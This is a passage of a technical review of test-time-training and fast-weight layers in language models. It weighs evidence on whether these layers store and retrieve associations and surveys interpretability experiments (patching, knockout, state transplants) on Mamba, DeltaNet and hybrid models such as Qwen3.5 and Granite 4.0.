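**Extra inner steps.** Liu and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps per update in trained models. The inner loss fell, but both the language model and the view-drawing model got steadily worse. This is weak evidence against memory, because the rest of each model had learned to work with the original number of steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch, which could also harm a model that does store and retrieve facts.

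Other designs do benefit from extra steps. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) stores a list of key-value pairs by taking gradient steps on eight vectors placed before a model's input, while all the weights stay frozen. The model must then return one value without seeing the list. With 96 pairs, a model trained to take one step answered 33% of questions correctly, and a model trained to take five answered 88%. Some models also improved when they took more steps than in training, and accuracy rose as the inner loss fell.

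**Gradient ascent** pushes the inner model's output away from the value it is supposed to store. Liu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch with gradient ascent, so that the other weights could adapt. The inner loss went up, as expected, but performance stayed about the same.

A memory can retrieve stored values even when its queries and keys have different distributions. Liu and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of the view-drawing model in two dimensions, and the two formed separate clouds in layer after layer. They conclude that the inner model receives queries unlike anything it was trained on, so its outputs can't be reliable retrieval. But suppose a matrix stores two values under the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the queries are (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). The queries lie far from the keys, yet each returns exactly the right value because the third number doesn't affect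 the output. A nonlinear memory isn't guaranteed to do this, but the outer loop does train it on the queries it will receive.

Replacing queries with keys in softmax attention would make most tokens attend mainly to themselves. The same replacement made almost no difference in the TTT models, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the query isn't used to look anything up. But a memory can still retrieve what it stored when it uses the same address for writing and reading, as Ba and colleagues' network did in the letter-digit test. LaCT's language model also reads from memory for each chunk before writing that chunk to memory, so a token's key can still retrieve what the model stored earlier for similar tokens.

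None of the measures in the table tests recall directly. LaCT's language model has softmax attention over recent tokens, which can compensate for poor recall in most predictions. The passkey tests in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* showed that a TTT layer can lose most of its recall with hardly any effect on perplexity, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed here.

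### The inner loop as a sum over past tokens

Liu and colleagues argue instead that a TTT layer is a form of linear attention. Their theorem covers any inner model whose last layer is a plain matrix without a bias. Such a model can be written as f(x) = W φ(x), where W is that matrix and φ is all the earlier layers.

For any inner loss, the gradient for W is the gradient at the output multiplied by φ(k)ᵀ. A gradient step therefore adds a rank-1 matrix u φ(k)ᵀ, where u is the gradient at the output times −η, and η is the step size. After t tokens,

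W_t = W_0 + u_1 φ_1(k_1)ᵀ + … + u_t φ_t(k_t)ᵀ

Here φ_i is φ as it stood when token i arrived. If φ* is its latest version, the output for a query q is

y_t = W_0 φ*(q) + (φ_1(k_1) · φ*(q)) u_1 + … + (φ_t(k_t) · φ*(q)) u_t

This has the form of linear attention, with φ_i(k_i) as the keys and u_i as the values. With the dot-product loss, u_i is η v_i. With squared error, it is the delta rule's correction. Momentum multiplies each u_i by another number.

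The inner loop normally updates φ as well, so each φ_i depends on all the tokens before token i, and deleting token 40 would change the terms for every later token. The layer also processes the query with a newer version of φ than it used for the keys. The output is still a sum with one term per token, but one cannot remove a token's contribution just by dropping its term, as one can in additive linear attention.

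LaCT adds two more complications. It rescales its matrices after every update, so older terms shrink or grow by amounts that depend on everything written since. It can also orthogonalise each update, which makes the update about equally strong in all its directions. Liu and colleagues' formula orthogonalises each token's term separately, but LaCT orthogonalises an accumulated total. For a single positive number, orthogonalising means replacing it with 1, so orthogonalising 2 and 3 separately and adding the results gives 2, while orthogonalising their sum gives 1. The formula for LaCT is therefore not exact when the layer uses this step.

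Some of these complications turn out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues simplified the language model one step at a time:

| Simplification, added to those above it | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.43 |
| Update only the last matrix | 15.93 |
| Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 |
| Replace the inner network with a single matrix | 16.23 |
| Remove the learned step sizes | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
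| Remove orthogonalisation | 16.80 |

The best version keeps φ fixed. If the layer also doesn't rescale its weights or orthogonalise its updates, the sum over tokens is exact, and each term depends only on its own token and the query. This is encouraging for interpretability, since updating φ is the hardest part to analyse and didn't improve the model.

The theorem doesn't settle whether the layer is a memory. Liu and colleagues describe the layer as mixing features rather than retrieving by similarity, but each term in their sum is weighted by a dot product between a key and a query, which measures similarity. Linear attention itself stores values under keys, as the two-key example showed, although it returns them mixed together. The theorem does change the description of what the layer stores, from v_i under k_i to u_i under φ_i(k_i).

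### Why gradient ascent can do as well

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) gives a reason why the gradient-ascent result is compatible with memory. Suppose a layer with a dot-product loss starts from a weight of 0 and writes the value 3 under the key 1, with a step size of 0.5. Gradient descent moves the weight to 1.5. Gradient ascent moves it to −1.5, which stores the same association with the opposite sign. If the next layer of the gradient-ascent model multiplies the result by −1, both models produce the same output.

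Hu proves that this also works when the inner model has nonlinear earlier layers. Hu starts with a model that uses ascent, reverses the sign of its starting matrix W_0 and of the weights that read the layer's output, and switches to descent. The gradient for W doesn't depend on W, so the two models' W matrices remain exact opposites after every write. The gradient for the earlier layers changes sign when W does, which cancels the switch from ascent to descent, so those layers stay identical. Both models therefore give the same outputs throughout.

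Liu and colleagues also attribute their result to the outer loop absorbing the sign. But if an ascent model can compute exactly what a descent model computes, it stores associations whenever the descent model does. Equal performance after retraining is therefore not evidence against memory. Hu's proof shows only that separately trained models could find matching solutions, not that they do.

Squared error has no such symmetry, because ascent increases the difference between the stored and intended values at every write. In a small test with eight classes, Hu trained models with plain squared error, using descent in some and ascent in others. Descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. Guessing would be expected to reach 12.5%, so the outer loop can adapt surprisingly well to a bad inner update.

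### Do the updates matter?

The dispute involves three easily confused claims: that the updates affect what a model predicts, that they store associations, and that they correct errors in what the layer has already stored. The first claim has the clearest support. Hu changed the inner updates of two released TTT-Linear models without retraining them, then had both predict the same 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace* in 2,048-token passages, with a reset after each.

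| Inner update | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the memory's own prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with each gradient rescaled to its original length | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| None (fast weights frozen) | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the fast weights more than quadrupled perplexity. In these models, TTT layers replace attention, so freezing them removes the main way for information to pass from one token to later ones. One would expect this damage whether the layers retrieve facts or do something else with earlier text. Reversing the sign was much worse than freezing, but this doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, because Hu's models had no chance to adapt.

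The updates can matter much less in models that also have attention. The smaller language model of Cai and colleagues, for example, did almost as well with all writes blocked. A model can therefore have fast weights without relying on them much.

### Do they store associations?

To find out whether a layer stores associations, researchers have to test whether particular items can be recovered from it. Kuratov and colleagues trained small TTT-Linear and LaCT models on their task of recalling pairs from a list. Both could do it, although accuracy fell as the list grew. This shows that such layers can store associations when they are trained on a task that requires it, but not how much they do so in an ordinary language model.

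Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, measured how well trained language models could reproduce values from keys within a layer. After a text of 32,000 tokens, a DeltaNet's final matrices had 71% less error than its starting matrices. In a new design with two matrices per memory, the error fell by 82%. The layers clearly fit their keys to their values, but part of the improvement could come from learning what most values in a text have in common, without storing any one of them accurately.

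*Mem-TTT* (2026) shows this problem in models that control robots. It adds a TTT memory to the models and trains it explicitly to recall earlier observations. In one test, the recall error was 0.079 with writes and 1.173 without, so the memory worked. *Mem-TTT* then tested a memory trained to make four writes on a run of 128. The inner loss for the first four items stayed at about a third of its value in an unwritten memory, which suggests that they were still stored. But the recall error for those items rose from 11% to 111% of the error of an unwritten memory. The inner loss had stayed low because the background in the robot's view didn't change, even though the memory had lost the items themselves.

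*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) gives the most direct look at the contents of a trained memory. Its memory layer is a table with 262,144 slots. Each token reads only eight of them, and a gradient step every 512 tokens rewrites the slots that those tokens read. The targets for this step come from the next token, so a slot learns what tends to follow. Because each token uses so few slots, Zhao and Jones could label a slot with the text last written to it.

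In one test, researchers hid five ID codes, each with a six-digit number, in a 4,000-token text. A small model read the text four times and, when asked for the number that belonged to ID 8320, correctly answered 964876. For each digit, the model read 16 slots across its two memories. Over the whole answer, about two thirds of these slots held the right next digit from the right place in the text.

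For the first digit, however, only 7 of the 16 slots did, and some of the others held digits from different codes. The first digit is the better test of an association, because the model has to get from the ID to its number. For later digits, it can also look up what followed the digit it just produced. This is also a single example, and the labels show what the model read but not whether its answer depended on it. Testing that would require deleting those slots and asking again.

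Recall also improved with repeated reading. In models without full attention, accuracy was often below 10% after one reading, above 50% after two and above 70% after further readings. Extra inner updates improved this memory's recall without retraining, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that each update rewrites only the slots that the text uses.

Zhao and Jones also looked at a gate that controls how much the model relies on this memory and how strongly it writes each token there. When the model read an article about the company Sakana AI, which was new to it, the gate in the upper layer opened mainly for rare names, such as those of the founders. The gate in the lower layer stayed open for almost every token. When full attention was available, the models learned to keep the gates nearly closed.

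The information stored in the memory didn't last. Zhao and Jones let the memory adapt to six kinds of text in turn, including legal documents and mathematics, with 4 million tokens of each. Predictions improved for each kind as the memory adapted to it, but most of that gain disappeared as the memory adapted to later kinds.

These results are good evidence that a gradient-updated memory can store and retrieve particular items. But Zhao and Jones designed their layer for this purpose, and its sparse table makes it much easier to inspect than the dense networks in LaCT. Whether LaCT's language models store individual facts in the same way remains open.

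### Do they correct errors?

A memory corrects errors if each write accounts for what the memory already returns for the key, as in the delta rule. LaCT uses a dot-product loss, so it can store a new value but doesn't explicitly remove the old one.

TTT-Linear uses squared error, which should include the correction, but before computing the error it normalises the prediction and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Normalising gives every prediction the same length, so shrinking the prediction doesn't change the loss. Hu shows that when all the gains are equal, the prediction's contribution to the gradient almost entirely cancels. The gains are equal at the start of training, so these layers begin with almost no explicit error correction.

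Training then makes the gains unequal. In three released models, the part of the gradient that came from the prediction averaged 25% to 32% of the size of the whole gradient. Removing it raised perplexity by about 3%, and rescaling the remaining gradient to the original length made almost no difference. So the models make some use of this term, but removing it matters far less than freezing the updates. Without the term, the update still depends on the memory's contents through the normalisation, and may correct some errors that way.

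This evidence is limited because it comes from one book, which the models may have seen in training, and no passage was chosen for revising an earlier fact. A model might become much worse at updating a delivery date after an amendment while its perplexity on a novel barely changes. Similarly, Hatamizadeh and colleagues' delta-rule layer got worse mainly at retrieval when its correction was removed.

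Small step sizes could also make correction slow. In the smaller TTT-Linear model, the typical step multiplied by the squared length of the key ranged from 0.001 to 0.042 across layers. Under the plain delta rule, one write at 0.042 would replace about 4% of what the key returned before. The normalisation changes the actual amount, so Hu doesn't treat this as a measure of how fast the model can revise a fact.

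Li and colleagues tested correction another way, by training two versions of a LaCT-type model with about 550 million parameters. One computed each update from the current fast weights, and the other computed every update from the starting weights, ignoring all earlier writes. The version that ignored earlier writes averaged 37.9% on three retrieval tests, against 28.3% for the other.

This is weak evidence that taking account of earlier writes does harm, because the whole advantage came from the easiest test, where the version that ignored them scored 91% and the version that used the current weights scored 45%. On the two harder tests, the version that used the current weights did better, with 28% against 16% and 12% against 7%. Li and colleagues suspect that a nonlinear memory is hard to train in a single pass over a text, so their new design gives each of the two matrices its own delta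 rule. With this design, the average rose to 50.5%.

Overall, the evidence that error correction is useful is good for layers that apply the delta rule at every token and weaker for the released TTT-Linear models. Results are mixed for layers that update in large chunks. Tang and colleagues found no difference in validation loss between squared error and the dot product.

### Why the inner loss is not an explanation

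A TTT layer's inner loss determines only how the layer changes its fast weights for given keys and values. The outer loop shapes those keys and values to improve the model's predictions, so the inner loss alone doesn't show what the layer does, even though it appears to define the layer's task. Cai and colleagues point out that the two loops optimise different quantities. If the slow weights gave every token the same value, the inner loss could fall almost to zero while the memory held nothing specific to the text.

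Kuratov and colleagues found a less extreme case. Their inner loss weights every token in the list of key-value pairs equally, so it rewards storing the keys as much as the values. But the trained memory mostly stored the values. Further gradient steps reduced the loss on the values but left the loss on the keys almost unchanged. The questions always supplied the key and asked for the value, so the outer loop did not reward reproducing keys.

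Nobody can work out how an ordinary language model adds two numbers or recalls a capital city just from knowing that it was trained to predict the next token. Similarly, the inner loss of a TTT layer, whether low or high, doesn't show whether a delivery date is stored in the fast weights. To find out, researchers have to change the date in the text, or the weight update that followed it, and check whether the later answer changes.

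## Circuits in networks with changing weights

To find out whether a stored date affects a later answer, researchers have to trace it through the network. A simple argument suggests that the usual methods for this can't work on fast weights:

1. A circuit is a set of fixed connections between parts of a network.
2. Fast weights are connections that change while the network runs.
3. Methods for finding circuits therefore can't explain a computation that runs through fast weights.

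The second premise is true by definition. The first premise is too strict, since it would rule out well-known circuits in ordinary transformers. Even someone who accepts it can redraw a network with fast weights so that all its connections are fixed. But the argument does point to a real difficulty, because many tokens share one matrix and are hard to separate afterwards.

### Ordinary circuits also depend on the input

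In a transformer, attention scores differ from text to text. The two-head circuit that continues repeated text relies on this, since the token it copies might be 5 positions back or 5,000. It still counts as one circuit because the slow matrices that compute its queries and keys stay the same.

Current tracing tools freeze the attention scores. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure for ordinary language models. Researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP using a few features at a time, and fix the attention scores at their values on one prompt. Each feature's activation is then a linear function of earlier features' activations, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a version of Gemma 3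 that also accepts images, and notes that the model becomes linear only around the given input. The resulting graph of contributions covers only one prompt and doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

One could treat a linear fast-weight layer the same way, by freezing the number that multiplies each earlier token's value in the layer's output. This leaves out how the model computed the keys, queries and gates that determine those numbers.

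### Unrolling the network over time

The other reply to the argument is to draw a separate copy of the layer for every token. The first copy takes the starting matrix W_0 and the first token's key, value and gates, and produces W_1. The second copy does the same with W_1 and the second token, and produces W_2. Every copy uses the same formula and the same slow weights, so W_1 and W_2 are values that pass along fixed connections, as activations do. The same unrolling works for test-time training, where the formula includes a gradient step.

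*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this structure to estimate how much each input token contributed to an output (attribution). In a Gated DeltaNet layer, it starts from the layer's output and works backwards through the memory updates. At each update, it passes part of the contribution back to the previous matrix and part to the current token's key, value and gates. To get from token 500 to token 40, it goes through all the updates in between, but a single backward pass covers the whole text.

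Unrolling a network over a text of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 copies of every layer, and a circuit in the unrolled network connects particular positions in that text. To say anything about other texts, researchers have to describe the circuit by roles, such as "the token after the second name". So circuit methods can apply to fast weights in principle, but only experiments can show whether they produce useful explanations.

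### Facts and names in Mamba

Most of these experiments are on Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. Its state also has the form of a fast-weight matrix with forget gates. Before each write, a short convolution mixes the token's vector with those of the few tokens before it.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried several methods developed for transformers on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They began with activation patching, using pairs of prompts such as one about the sport Michael Jordan played and the same prompt with Pelé's name. Across 400 facts, the early and middle layers at the last token of the name and the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Transformers show the same pattern.

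Rank-1 edits to facts, such as making the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, also transferred from transformers to Mamba. Mamba has no MLP layers, but Sharma and colleagues achieved high scores on 2,000 such edits by changing any one of three other matrices in a range of early and middle layers. The matrix that produces each layer's output worked best. They found no component that was important at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt, whereas transformers do have such components.

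However, the model had learned these facts in training, so they were in its slow weights. The fast weights only had to carry information about a name to the end of a short prompt.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a task whose answer is found only in the prompt. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, Lucas. A 370-million-parameter Mamba model answers about 96% of these prompts correctly.

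Layer 39 of the model's 48 was a bottleneck. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time, choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Its convolution moves each name one position forward, so the name enters the state with the next token.

For each name, they then averaged the vectors that layer 39 passes to its state. In new prompts, they subtracted one name's average from these vectors and added another's, and the model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that particular writes to the state carry the names. Averages from the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for names that appeared a second time.

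An automated search found a smaller set of connections that still gave 85% accuracy. It scored connections separately at each token position, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe them by role, such as the first or second name. For some other tests, they could use only prompts with the names in the same positions. They don't yet know what the layers before layer 39 contribute, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer.

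### Removing one token's influence

Attention knockout did not transfer to Mamba at first. In a transformer, researchers use it to stop token 300 from receiving anything directly from token 40 through a given head, by setting one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent in Mamba by calculating what the state retained from token 40 and subtracting it from the read at token 300, but the model could often still refer to the removed token.

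The reason is that the convolution spans four tokens, so the writes of tokens 41, 42 and 43 also contain information from token 40. One would have to subtract those parts too, but they have no unique value because a nonlinear function, SiLU, comes between the convolution and the write. Suppose the convolution adds 1 from token 40 to 2 from token 41. SiLU turns this 3 into 2.86, while it would turn 2 into 1.76 and 1 into 0.73. Token 40's share of the result is 1.10 if we define it as the amount lost by removing token 40, and 0.73 if we define it as what token 40 produces alone.

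Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's vector with an average vector before the convolution, which blocks the token's information from reaching any later token through that layer. The results on 700 facts resembled those for transformers. But this also changes every token between the name and the last token, so it can't show what the last token received directly from the name.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut single connections between tokens. In the unrolled form of a Mamba layer, one matrix entry determines how much an earlier token contributes to a later one, and they set that entry to zero in nine neighbouring layers at once. On 672 facts that all the models answered correctly, cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in late-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer in Mamba,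 Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The words that specify the relation, such as "is owned by", mattered in GPT-2's early layers but only in the later layers of the Mamba models.

These experiments show that the direct path from the subject matters. But the cut may not remove all of a token's information, because some can still leak through the convolution. The cut may also disturb the model in other ways. In Mamba, stopping the last token from passing information to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues don't explain this, but removing information alone seems unlikely to have this effect.

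They also sorted the parts of the state by how quickly they forget. Cutting only the slowest third had about the same effect as cutting everything, while cutting the fastest third had little or none. This makes tracing easier, because researchers can concentrate on the slowest third.

### Where recall takes place

Fast weights may contribute less to recalling information from context than their design suggests. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on lists such as A 2 C 3 F 9, each followed by one of its letters. If that letter is C, the answer is 3. They replaced the C in the list with another letter, then restored the original activations at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring them at the 3 repaired the answer, the model must already have attached C to 3 there, as the two-head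 transformer circuit does.

Transformers worked that way, but in Mamba and DeltaNet, only restoring the final letter helped, so the first layer had completed the whole lookup. In the largest DeltaNet, restoring it raised the probability of the correct answer from about 1% to 85%, the same as without the replacement.

But in Mamba's first layer, the convolution paired each key with its value, and the model used the state only for retrieval. Someone looking for the pairing step in the fast weights would have missed it. Mamba failed the task without the convolution. On another task, where the two items were not always next to each other, Mamba could learn without the convolution. It then used two layers much as a transformer does, so the type of layer doesn't determine the circuit.

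In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found a two-step mechanism in full-size language models, both transformers and Mamba models. In a multiple-choice question, "gather" heads collect each option's content at its last token. "Aggregate" heads then bring the relevant option to the end of the prompt. In a pruned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, disabling one such head reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 66% to 25%, the same as guessing.

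Mamba models need more heads than Llama for the second step. The pruned Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its score. A model with Mamba-2 layers needed two to keep 95%, and one with the original Mamba layers needed four to keep 86%.

Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to differences in models and tasks. Arora and colleagues used models of at most three layers on artificial tasks, while Bick and colleagues used ordinary language models on natural text. This explanation seems plausible, and it means that a circuit found in a small model is only weak evidence about a large one.

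Hybrid models divide the work differently again. In Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, disabling the aggregating function of nine attention heads reduced MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9% but hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge. Softmax attention evidently performs most of the lookup there, which leaves open what the fast weights contribute.

### How a hybrid model finds an entry

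Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, answered this in November for Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, followed by a question about one of them and the beginning of the answer, so the next token should be the value. The four main models they studied solved at least 99% of these prompts.

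The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has a softmax layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, and Zeng and colleagues treat each group of three as a block. To find where the lookup happens, they cut off the network after each layer and had it answer from that point. Accuracy stayed at chance until layer 19, a softmax layer, and then jumped. They call this layer the reader.

The blocks were tested by removal and by transplant. Removal sets the output of a block's linear attention to zero at every token. A transplant uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, such as one about banana and one about ginger, and copies the block's output at the final token from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. If the model then gives banana's value, the block's output was enough to determine what the model looked up.

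| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers that a transplant redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 100% | 0.83 | – |
| Encode (layers 0 to 2) | 1% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Address (layers 16 to 18, just before the reader) | 100% | 0.06 | 99% |

When the prompt was written in two other ways, transplanting the Address block redirected 97% and 98% of answers, while transplanting any other block had no effect.

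The Encode block preserves the identity of each token. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear function of each token's vector, lookup accuracy stayed at 100%. Such a function has no memory, so the lookup didn't need anything stored in the block's fast weights. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so predicting ordinary text must depend on either those fast weights or something else the block computes.

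The Address block mainly shapes the reader's query. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the reader's query with the one it would have computed without this block, the reader attended most to the right entry in only about half the prompts. When they replaced the keys instead and kept the original query, it did so in every prompt.

They then tested the fast weights directly, which is possible because fast weights are stored in memory, unlike a transformer's effective weights. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token and copied the recurrent states of all three Address layers from one run to the other. The model then processed the receiving run's own final token and gave the other prompt's answer 99% of the time. Copying the states of two earlier blocks, or the input to the Address block at the final token, had no effect.

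So the Address block's fast weights held the key to look up, and the softmax layer found the value. If this also holds for longer texts, a hybrid model that answers a question about a contract's delivery date may be using its fast weights to keep track of the question while it reads the date from the cache. But these prompts repeat the key just before the answer ("The value of mango is"), so the state only had to hold it for a few tokens, and the experiment is weak evidence about memory over 90 pages. The experiment also moved whole states, so it didn't identify which write carried the key.

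### Why removal and transplants disagree

Removing the Address block left accuracy at 100%, so the block looks dispensable, but it determines the answer in the transplant test. Both results are possible if another part of the model carries the same information more weakly.

Suppose the Address block adds 5 points to the entry for ginger and some later blocks add 1 point. If the Address block is removed, ginger still leads by 1 to 0. With a transplant, the Address block adds its 5 points to banana instead, and banana leads by 5 to 1. Zeng and colleagues give roughly this explanation. In Qwen3.5-9B, later linear-attention blocks carry a weaker signal about the question, which is enough for two later softmax layers to find the value. Removing the block didn't change accuracy, but the reader no longer tracked the entry, and the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one roughly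 halved.

The Encode block shows the opposite pattern. Removing it ruins the token identities that everything else depends on, but its output at the final token doesn't specify which entry to find. A researcher who used only removal would have concluded that the Encode block controls retrieval and the Address block hardly matters.

Transplants can also mislead near the end of a network, where nearly any transplant will succeed because the copied vector already contains the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) copied the output of the second-to-last layer of a small Mamba model at the answer position and recovered about 98% of the gap between the original and corrupted runs on two tasks. Copying the last layer's output recovers all of it by construction. Transplanting the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B is more informative because the block is only about halfway through the network and the transplant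 changed where the reader attended.

### Moving the circuit between models

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 come from different developers and update their fast weights differently. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless replaced the Address block of one model with that of the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors and left both models' weights unchanged. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy. In the control, they switched off only the inserted block's linear attention.

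| Block from → into | Original block removed | Inserted block, linear attention off | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 21% | 46% |

The control also includes the fitted maps and fails, so the maps alone don't explain the results. The result in the last row is much weaker. Accuracy in that row is measured directly after layer 19 so that later layers can't compensate, and even the intact Qwen model reaches only 75% at that point. The larger Granite model also splits the computation between two Address blocks, which may not fit easily into a model that uses one.

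It is surprising that this works at all between two different update rules. The result suggests that training on ordinary text leads hybrid models to similar solutions, although the evidence comes from only two model families.

Larger Qwen3.5 models also divide the work. These figures are averages over the three ways of writing the prompt.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them all | Answers redirected by transplanting them all |
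|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the smaller models, the first reader influences the later ones, so a single block can steer them all. In the two largest models, different blocks steer different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. A researcher who tested the blocks of the 27-billion-parameter model one at a time would find no Address block.

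The same can happen within a block. No single layer of the Address block in the 0.8- or 9-billion-parameter model redirected any answers, although the whole block redirected 99%. Researchers therefore have to find the right unit of analysis by experiment, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with model size.

Size isn't the only factor. Removing all the Address blocks left the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 100% but reduced the 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 34%. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether this explains the difference.

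### Different sets of heads with the same effect

If several parts of a model carry the same information, a search may find one part and miss the others. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (June 2026), Jiang and Zhang found a clear case of this in Mamba-2's "state sink", the tendency of some heads to open a gate unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. This gate, called the time step, controls how strongly a token writes to the state and how much of the old state it replaces.

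In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and Zhang first selected the heads that respond specifically to the start marker, about 5% of the total. Silencing them raised the loss on the next few tokens by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did. (An increase of 1 nat divides the correct token's probability by about 2.7 on average.) They then selected the 254 heads with the highest activations. Only 13 of these were also in the first set, but silencing the second set raised the loss by 2.40 nats.

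The 13 shared heads don't explain this. When Jiang and Zhang left those alone, silencing the first set's unshared heads still raised the loss by 0.82 nats, while silencing the second set's had no clear effect. For predicting newlines, silencing the unshared heads of either set raised the loss, by 6.58 and 1.68 nats respectively. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the second set's unshared heads mattered instead of the first's.

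Both selection rules used the gate, but intervening on the gate changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output of the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gate intervention was fairly mild, since it left a learned baseline in place. Gates can matter more in other tasks. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) replaced gate values in Mamba with those from prompts that flagged the relevant information. Retrieval improved gradually as the replacement covered more layers, and the gates accounted for most of the model's errors.

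After the heads in the first set were silenced, the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model went from finding the hidden item in all 30 texts to finding it in none. Silencing an equal number of other heads with strong gate activity left retrieval intact.

The two almost separate sets of heads could be parts of one larger circuit that needs both, rather than two rival circuits. Silencing either set would then disrupt the same circuit. Jiang and Zhang have shown that neither selection rule finds the whole circuit, and that a set of heads can be incomplete even if silencing it has a large effect.

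Jiang and Zhang suggest a quick check, which is to select heads by a second rule and then silence the heads that only one of the two rules selected. As far as I can tell, this can expose an incomplete circuit but can't prove that a circuit is complete, since a third rule might select other heads. They didn't study hybrid models, so nobody knows whether the heads inside an Address block are any easier to identify.

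### Memories that are themselves networks

All these experiments use fast weights that a query reads through a matrix multiplication. Researchers have shown that in these layers, particular writes can carry a name, a state can carry the key for a lookup, and both can redirect an answer. There seems to be no comparable study of a TTT layer with a nonlinear memory, such as TTT-MLP or LaCT.

The closest work is probably Cai and colleagues' study of a memory shared by all layers. They blocked one layer from reading what another wrote. They also trained models in which the learning signal could not pass between layers through the memory, and performance fell. These tests show that layers exchange useful information, but they don't identify that information. Hu intervened on the update rule of trained TTT layers. This intervention changes every write at once, so it can't be used to trace a particular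 fact.

Moving a whole state should still work, since a small network's weights and any momentum are as easy to copy as a matrix. The timing would have to change, because a question in LaCT's current chunk isn't in the fast weights yet. A better test would put the dictionary in an early chunk, beyond the reach of the attention window, and transplant the fast weights from a run with different values. If the answer changed to match the transplanted run, the fast weights would have carried the value itself, which the tests on Qwen3.5 and Granite did not show.

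Separating the contributions of individual tokens would be harder. For example, a memory might multiply its query by two weights in turn, both starting at 1. If one token raises the first weight to 2 and another raises the second to 2, a query of 1 returns 4. Removing either token would lower the output to 2, and removing both would lower it to 1. Each token therefore seems to contribute 2, but together they contribute only 3.

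Attention knockout in Mamba needs a term for each pair of tokens that researchers can remove without affecting the others, and a memory like this has no such terms. Researchers can still leave out a token's write and replay everything after it, but that measures the write's total effect, including its effect on later writes. Liu and colleagues' simplified version of LaCT avoids this problem by keeping the earlier layers of its memory fixed, and it predicted text slightly better than the original. If developers adopted it, the methods that work for linear attention would mostly carry over.

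## Reading and replacing single weight updates

Copying whole matrices between runs of Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 showed that fast weights carried the key for a lookup, but not which write had stored it. Researchers can record or delete any single write v kᵀ, but they can't read its meaning from a record of 256 numbers. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore adapted sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers normally train on activations, to fast weights.

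### Atoms with the shape of a write

Each dictionary entry of an ordinary SAE, called an atom, is a single vector. An atom can't replace a write, because a write needs one direction for queries to match and another for the value it returns.

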